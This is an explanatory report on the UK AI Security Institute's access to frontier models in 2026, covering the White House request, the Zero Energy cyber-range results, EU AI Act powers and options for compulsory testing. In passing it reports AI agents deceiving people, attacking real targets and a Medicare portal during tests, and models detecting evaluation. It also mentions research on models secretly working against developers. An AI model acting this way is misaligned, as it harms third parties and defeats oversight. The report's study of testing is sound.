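Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It made Fable 5.1 generally available but said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". UK AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had released a model without giving it to the institute beforehand.

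Like the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model, as Ticong (2026) explains in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Mythos 5.1 lets approved researchers do sensitive cyber and biology work that Fable 5.1 blocks. The institute could therefore test Fable 5.1 as a customer, but could not test what the model could do without its safeguards.

UK AISI's lack of access to the new model mattered more than usual. The previous version, Mythos 5, had behaved worst in the institute's July runs, and Anthropic now said that the new one was much better. In Anthropic's own simulations, the share of runs with severely harmful actions had fallen from roughly 80% to about 30%, though the company warned that the test did not predict real-world behaviour. UK AISI had found the previous model deceiving people, so it was well placed to check the improvement.

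GPT-6 Astra came out two days after Mythos 5.1, and the institute tested it before release. The Cabinet Office pointed to the Astra test when journalists asked about Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Narayan had refused in January to give a "running commentary" on which models the institute was testing. By September the government was publicizing the Astra test within days, but the public learned from the Financial Times that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. The newspaper reported that officials privately worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

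Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the newspaper's report at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September. Andy Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also make the country safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

More information came from a correspondence that began over an inquiry into AI and work, for which the Commons Business and Trade Committee had asked in July to meet the institute. On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that nobody had confirmed the request until that week. The institute had then proposed a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. Byrne wanted an answer by 15 September and did not mention Mythos.

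In his reply, De Zoete acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model, but said it still received some of the world's most capable models before release, including Astra. He said its relationships with companies let it test "models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Ministers had been claiming more. In May, one told the Commons that the institute engaged with all the leading companies before they deployed their models.

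According to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute also wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. So Anthropic had not singled out Britain, but this does not explain why the institute, which had received Mythos 5, was now treated like any other foreign organisation. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

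### The request reported on 24 September

Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* notes that Politico cited one person familiar with the matter and one senior administration official. The official said the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official also said that the British could not go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

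A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request is fairly well established because anonymous sources in both governments have confirmed it. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

The effect of the request is less certain. Politico wrote that Anthropic "appears" to have complied, citing Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later stated as fact that the request had led Anthropic to withhold the model. The reports don't give a date for the request, so it may have come after Anthropic's decision on 1 September. Anthropic's announcement is better evidence of a link, because the company said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to expand access to more partners at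 home and abroad. American officials evidently had some part in deciding who got the model.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI withheld a model from Britain. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to the models both companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5, and described it as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. This was Kelly's interpretation of the timing, and neither company confirmed it.

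Politico thought the request forced the companies to choose between disappointing the British institute and angering the White House, according to *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek summary of its story on enikos.gr. Anthropic had more reason to be careful than OpenAI, because the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year and the Commerce Department had shut down its best models in June.

The British government didn't protest in public. It said the institute "continues to work closely" with the US government and both companies, and officials played down the effect, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The timing was awkward for Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations presenting Britain as an "honest broker" on AI and its institute as a natural leader in testing. He wanted one set of global principles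 and standards, while Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

### Had this been the policy for every new model?

The official's claim was about the order of testing. It would be wrong if Britain had tested American models before the Americans did, or without having to wait for them, but British testing before release would not by itself disprove it.

| Model | Known US government involvement | Did UK AISI test it before release? |
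|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | NSA was using it by early May | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | Ordered foreign access cut off after release | Yes |
| GPT-5.6, June | Asked for release to approved partners only | Not clear |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Coordinated with Anthropic on wider access | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Not clear | Yes |

The dates when American testers finished with each model are not public, so the table cannot settle the question. It is still hard to believe that the claim describes long-standing practice. In autumn 2024 the two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together and published joint reports. In May 2026 CAISI was only just signing agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, and the White House was still deciding whether to have a formal review at all. In August the White House was finalising a review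 that left out open models, including some of the most capable available.

The policy was therefore at most a few months old and covered only closed models. Britain still received Astra before its release during that time. American testers may have finished with Astra first, in which case the official's account would be accurate and Britain's wait was too short to do harm. Or the White House may not yet have applied the rule to OpenAI.

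Mythos 5 is harder to explain. As Ticong points out, UK AISI was still able to test it, although Anthropic had limited that model to selected American organisations as well after a US government review. Officials may have tightened the rule between June and September and then described it as if it had always existed, or Anthropic may have become more cautious after the June order. The evidence fits either explanation. In one case a foreign tester could lose access through an unannounced policy change, and in the other through a company's caution.

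### The reversal in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, and that American developers could again give Britain early access. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about it.

The next day Narayan gave a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He said the government had been working with the US government and the companies "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, The Indian Express noted, and the carefully chosen word "retain" let Narayan announce the good news without admitting the earlier loss.

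Narayan said the institute was now evaluating the latest generation of models, but the only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google had said it would limit the model to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request, however. The speech confirmed that Britain was testing a restricted American model, but not that Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1 or that OpenAI's next model would arrive early.

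The two sides published no agreement. NDTV Profit reported that The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying for the change. Narayan credited talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. Few governments could arrange something similar, and a smaller country whose institute lost access would have to rely on ordinary diplomacy.

When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was very confident Britain would be able to test the latest generation of models. He had said in the speech that dependence on foreign technology was a matter of national security and of "democratic power", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. An informal understanding with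 the Trump administration does little to reduce that dependence, because the officials who allowed the testing could stop it.

### Why the memoranda gave no protection

Britain had signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none of them helped in September. The US government was not a party to them, so Britain could not cite them in Washington. They were also voluntary, and the ones with Anthropic and OpenAI did not promise access to models.

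Firmer terms would have been of limited help. In June the Commerce Department issued a legal order, and American companies must obey American law whatever they have promised a foreign ministry. Even a binding testing contract would probably have given Britain a claim for damages at best, and it would not have secured access to the model.

As far as anyone has reported, the companies faced only a request in September. A binding promise to Britain might have made a difference, because Anthropic could have told the White House that withholding the model would break a contract. But its memorandum with Britain was voluntary, so it could withhold the model without legal consequences. Refusing the White House might have lost it government contracts or approval for its Glasswing partners, or led to another order like the one in June.

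Britain also had an April 2024 agreement with the United States on joint testing and, according to UK AISI, shared access to models. That agreement came closer to what Britain needed than any company memorandum, but it did not prevent the request. One reason may be that it linked UK AISI to its counterpart in the Commerce Department, while the request came from a White House office. The officials who wanted to cooperate with British testers may not have been the ones who decided what companies could send abroad.

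Other host countries are more exposed to such restrictions. The published terms of the Japanese, Australian and Korean agreements with American companies provide mostly for information sharing and joint research, so Washington could restrict access to models without forcing a company to break any of them. In November Byrne's committee, by then called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access before release. It also noted that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most advanced models.

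### The case for American review first, and the case against

The American argument is strongest for a model like Mythos. If a new model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs banks and power stations, the US government has good reason to want them fixed before anyone else sees the model, because many of the most attractive targets are American. Each additional group of users adds a risk of leaks. British testers do not normally hold the model's weights, so they could not easily leak the model itself, but they could learn of a weakness in American systems before American officials had fixed it.

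The American official quoted in Politico did not cite UK AISI's own record, although the institute's agents had acted against real people in the July runs. That record would not have been a very strong argument, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had also attacked outside organisations during tests that did not involve the institute.

Britain replied that AI risks "do not stop at national borders". Hospitals in Manchester and Minneapolis use much of the same software, and a fix Microsoft makes for one protects the other. But British organisations also run systems that no American agency will check. After UK AISI tested Mythos in April, the government could warn those organisations about what to expect. If the institute has to wait to test a model, the government's warning will also be delayed.

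A more practical objection is that the US government may have too few testers. In September, CAISI had only a few dozen technical staff and no permanent director, and the number of models it had to evaluate was growing, according to enikos.gr. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Making UK AISI wait until CAISI has finished testing a model slows the work without improving either team's testing, and it denies American officials an early second opinion. The White House and Congress were both pressing for more resources for CAISI, and this objection would be weaker if the money arrived.

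The security executives who opposed the June order objected more broadly that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, so restricting American models would hold back defenders and do little to stop attackers. The August review plan has the same weakness because it leaves out open models. The objection is stronger against cutting off customers than against asking an ally's testers to wait two weeks, since two weeks would rarely decide whether a bank had patched its systems. It is also stronger if the American review has no time limit, and the official did not give one.

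OpenAI took a position close to Britain's. In the week of the Politico story, it proposed that CAISI lead the development of international standards for monitoring AI, together with UK AISI and other national institutes. The proposal was partly self-interested, because OpenAI gains from having one set of tests instead of several.

The two governments had already tried an arrangement that could address most of the American concern. In joint tests in 2024, their institutes worked on the same model at the same time. They could test a model like Mythos 5.1 the same way and agree that neither would pass on a newly discovered flaw until the software's maker had fixed it. The United States would lose its head start on its allies, but it would learn what the model could do just as early.

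## Testing after access was restored and the case for legal powers, October to December 2026

Gemini 4 Argon, the only model Narayan named in October as under test, had launched on 30 September. Google had volunteered early access to the US government, according to The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. American officials may have had Argon first, so Britain's access to it does not show that Britain can now get a model before the Americans have finished with it.

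Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing, including tests for chemical and biological misuse. By 25 November, eight weeks after Argon's launch, UK AISI had posted no evaluation of it. The institute's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra had appeared less than four weeks after that model's launch. However, Google had held Argon back from general sale, and the institute may have been waiting for general sale to begin.

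It is unclear whether Anthropic has shared Mythos 5.1 with the institute since October, or whether the institute had access to Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2 before their release. In October the institute posted a study of why an older model, Mythos 5, attacked real targets in July. The first major test results it published after the reversal were for OpenAI's models.

### The Zero Energy range

On 1 December UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. The institute had spent five months building the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review its defences. Unlike The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview had finished in April, Zero Energy has no planted way in.

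Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes a range that imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Its Windows computers belong to three separately managed groups, for corporate, management and research work. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the machines looks for attacks automatically.

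The model starts on a computer loaded with hacking tools. It can reach the network but has no login. Its goal is to recover the password hash (a scrambled, stored form of the password) of the research group's main administrator account. An attacker can often use a Windows hash in place of the password, so recovering it would give the model control of the research machines. The institute gave the models no hints about how to reach this goal. It also kept internet access off, so no agent could repeat what happened in July.

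| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The Jakarta Post gave the model's time as "just over five hours", but that was its best run. Part of the fall in cost may come from cheaper tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced prices 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, with a bigger cut for input the model has already processed, which long runs tend to use heavily.

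A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. So the result does not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always succeeds, but it is much clearer than Mythos Preview's three successes in ten on an easier range.

The models worked out how the hardened services behaved by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. A model solved it the first time the institute used the test. If the best-equipped institute outside the United States can be that wrong about the coming months, a government that sees test results once a year will usually be relying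 on outdated ones.

### How far the result carries over to real networks

The test left out much of what an attacker would face. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards. No security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded to alarms. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. Its software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

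Two other limitations may have made the task easier. The institute had to turn off Credential Guard, a Windows feature meant to stop attackers stealing login secrets from memory, because it did not work well in the simulation. This could have mattered because the models' goal was to obtain a login secret. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pass off their connections as internal, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They had no passwords, but they started further inside the network than the institute had intended. The next version will have stronger isolation and test starting positions inside and outside the network separately.

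Irregular, the private tester whose agents accidentally attacked a real website, reached a more cautious result in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The results may differ because Irregular uses a stricter standard for "hardened", or because the router mistake helped the models in Zero Energy. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%. Zero Energy tested this ability least, since nobody was defending the network.

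The institute nevertheless calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a serious attacker could improve the model's performance with better software around it, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent. This minimum applies only to the simulated network, though, and a watchful security team could still stop an attack that succeeded there.

### The warning to British organisations

The NCSC published advice the same day. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security the NCSC commonly sees. Zero Energy may be better protected than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

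Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He advised them to take systems off the internet unless they need to be there, fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, and disconnect old systems they cannot update or monitor. He also advised them to use passkeys, keep tested backups and rehearse their response to an attack. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new, but said it had become more urgent. Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted attack the previous week had disabled several online services at the Department for Work and Pensions, leaving millions of people unable to manage their benefits for days.

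Haigh also expected open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, since UK AISI had found them four to six months behind the best closed models. This forecast goes further than the evidence, because UK AISI warned when it published that estimate in July that the gap did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If Haigh is right, any institute will be able to test that level of ability without asking a vendor, but attackers will have the same models.

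### Whether the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra early

UK AISI published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after OpenAI released the model, and it is unclear whether the institute had access before the release. The timing fits early access, because the institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-6 Astra before their launches and published its findings two to four weeks after them. It also fits access from launch day, because a typical run took less than a day and several could run at once. Either way, the institute needed OpenAI's help to test without safeguards.

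The safeguards protect the public from these abilities. OpenAI requires people who want to use GPT-6.2 Astra for cybersecurity to pass a separate check. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's system card, quotes the company as saying it changed what the model refuses after its resistance to jailbreaks got worse. OpenAI also found more signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. The Zero Energy runs give no evidence about how well the new refusals work in any language.

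Zero Energy also suggests that smaller institutes lack specialist staff and vendor cooperation more than money for tokens. At the median price, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000 in tokens, which even Australia's institute could afford. But it would struggle to find five months of specialist work to build the range, and it would need OpenAI to supply a model with its safeguards off.

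### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union has gone furthest in replacing a vendor's consent with a legal duty. Its 2024 AI Act puts the European Commission in charge of enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of new models have had to follow these rules since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

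The Commission's AI Office would normally start by using Article 91 to demand a developer's technical documentation and test results. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, Article 92 lets the office conduct its own evaluation of the model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, a danger from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU market. A scientific panel can prompt such an investigation by sending the office a warning.

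To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access through its API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce it. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market.

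It is unclear whether the Commission has used its power to evaluate a model. Four months is a short time to request documents, find them inadequate and consult the member states, so the lack of a public announcement would be weak evidence that it has not.

The main weakness is timing, because the Act regulates models on the European market and largely exempts research and development before that. UK AISI, which has no legal powers, can therefore see a model before the Commission can demand access. The EU's code of practice partly makes up for this, because companies that sign it commit to having qualified outsiders test their riskiest models before release. There are exceptions, including for models similar to one already shown to be safe, and developers can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025.

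The Commission could probably examine the Estonian version of ChatGPT, since the Act also lets the AI Office supervise products that a developer builds on its own model. But the power to evaluate is meant for breaches of the rules and Europe-wide dangers, so a chatbot that gave Estonian pupils a slanted account of the Soviet occupation would be unlikely to justify an evaluation. If a ministry builds its own system on a vendor's model, national authorities are mainly responsible for supervising it. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, those authorities can ask the AI Office to enforce access to information about the underlying model.

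An American order like the one in June would defeat these powers in practice, because a company that could not legally give foreigners access would have to stop selling the model in Europe. A company could more easily resist a request like September's. It could point to the fines, and since the Commission usually acts after release, the Commission would not be asking to test before the Americans.

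### The proposal to make testing compulsory in Britain

British ministers have not committed to seeking such powers. On 8 July 2026 the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard asked Narayan whether it was satisfactory that the institute could not compel companies to hand over models. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Narayan replied that he cared about the outcome more than the legal mechanism. He said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had obtained models before release through a law, and that Britain had got them by building an institute that was good at testing. He did not rule out a law later.

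This was a reasonable defence while the companies were cooperating. Korea, for example, had neither a law nor early access. But eight weeks later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, and Britain's expertise did not prevent this.

Maynard also complained about the quality of the testing, saying that UK AISI had been unable to verify how well the final configuration of GPT-5.5 worked and had only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time to test them. Narayan disputed that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. A law could address Maynard's complaint by setting a minimum testing period and requiring developers to supply the version they intend to release. None of the memoranda includes either requirement.

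In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in how Britain controls AI, including the lack of statutory powers over access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and a power to stop releases. Narayan had told Maynard that blocking releases was hardly practical when capable Chinese models were spreading openly. That is a serious argument against relying on a power to stop releases, but a much weaker one against compulsory testing, because UK AISI can download the open models and needs legal powers only for the closed ones.

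Any law would have to define what the institute tests. eWeek points out that testing could cover only the base model, or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access. A law limited to new frontier models would not cover the housing ministry's chatbot from the invented example, because the vendor made its changes after the global model's release. To cover the chatbot, Parliament would have to require systems to be tested again before a public body adopts them.

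Britain would also be putting pressure on the same companies as the EU, but with a smaller market. A vendor could launch late in Britain, as it could in Australia if the government there passes the rules it proposed in November. But a legal duty would give a company that wanted to sell its model in Britain the same defence against a White House request as a binding contract would. The duty would not override an American legal order.

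The government had not committed to a bill by August. It normally has two months to answer a committee report, so its reply to this one would be due in mid-January 2027. On 30 November Burnham said the world had reached a "tipping point" on AI and promised to put it at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. He hoped for a global agreement. The King was due to host an AI safety summit at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. Unlike a British law, an international agreement could bind the US government, but Trump had dismissed worldwide regulation in September.

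### Writing testing rights into the contract

A government can also bargain as a customer, without a new law. A ministry could refuse to buy a chatbot unless the contract lets the national institute test it. The contract could give the institute an isolated copy of the product as the ministry will run it, several weeks for testing, records of what the system did, and notice before the vendor replaces the underlying model. It could also let the ministry suspend the service without penalty if a test goes badly. eWeek suggests that buyers ask vendors how they limit an agent's permissions and outside connections, and which actions need a person's approval. The answers would also help testers decide what to test first.

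This is the best option for a localised version, because that is what the ministry is buying. It would have suited Estonia's version of ChatGPT. Britain got a similar result by running GOV.UK Chat itself.

The clause would cover only what the state buys. A model that no ministry uses can still help someone attack a hospital, and a vendor might accept tests of its product while refusing to supply a version without safeguards. A small country may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, especially if it gets the product free. The ministry using the product may not want a test that could embarrass it, so it would be better for the finance ministry or parliament to require the clause in every such contract.

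The September request would not have affected a clause like this, because it concerned models not yet on sale. The June order would have ended both the service and the testing. Compensation would be little help to a ministry whose benefits chatbot had stopped working, so the contract should also make it easy to switch to another model.

### Private evaluators inside the company

In November 2026, OpenAI announced safety agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the work, the four organisations can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible. This is deeper access than OpenAI is known to have given UK AISI for its safeguard tests.

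Apollo Research will study whether selected models, some unreleased, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models as they train.

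Much of this work happens before institutes' pre-release tests, so it might have caught behaviour like that of the agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

OpenAI chose the evaluators, however, and can decide what they see. Its reasons for inviting them were partly political. It linked the agreements to the White House accord it had signed in September, and California sued it over safety failures around the time of the announcement. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. All four organisations can remain independent under these conditions, but a foreign government has no say in what they study and may learn only what they publish.

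ITPro's account of the agreements does not mention a national version or tests in other languages. A host government could pay one of these organisations to test its chatbot, but the organisation would need the access a ministry can grant, and the agreements with OpenAI would add little.

An American evaluator could keep working under an order barring foreigners if its staff were American. Apollo Research, which grew up around Britain's institute, would be more vulnerable to such an order. Private evaluators would therefore be most likely to keep their access when the host country had the least influence over them. Even then, the US government could object to their sharing unpublished results abroad.

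### Moving the institutes away from pre-release access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri respond to the September request by questioning how much UK AISI should depend on early access. They note that its access was restored after 17 days, and argue that it can no longer take such access for granted. The 17 days run from Politico's story to The Telegraph's, but Mythos 5.1 had come out more than three weeks before the first, so the real interruption was probably longer.

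They want a change of emphasis but do not propose that the institute stop testing before release. They suggest, among other things, that it help build a British industry of private testing firms. Several other institutes already use its open-source testing software, Inspect, which could become the industry's standard. The institute would help set requirements for testing AI in sensitive national infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of testing bodies, could certify the firms that meet them. The government would have to widen the institute's remit for this.

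They also want more research on neglected problems, such as how to identify an AI agent and trace its actions. They think it would help the institute act as an honest broker that Britain is not one of the AI superpowers, the United States and China. They warn against stretching its staff too far, for example by having the institute lead the public sector's adoption of AI.

The domestic firms would be the most useful part of this for testing localised versions. With the ministry's permission, a certified firm could test a benefits chatbot in Welsh, or in the broken English that many claimants write. UK AISI has no brief to look for unfair answers, and a firm with a narrower contract would not need one. But a firm that depends on vendors or ministries for repeat business has a reason to go easy on them. Certification shows that the firm is competent but does not remove that incentive.

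Most of this work could also continue even if Washington refused, because nobody needs American permission to develop testing methods, examine open-weight models or test a product that a ministry already uses. The institute could also lend its cyber ranges to partners such as Australia and Korea, which would save them months of work.

Without early access, UK AISI would give fewer early warnings. It needed OpenAI models with their safeguards off to produce the Zero Energy results, which the NCSC used to tell British organisations to revise their risk assessments. An institute that tested only open models might have given the same warning months later, when attackers could download models with similar abilities. Early access also helps the institute recruit the people Cavanaugh and Camilleri would want to do the other work.
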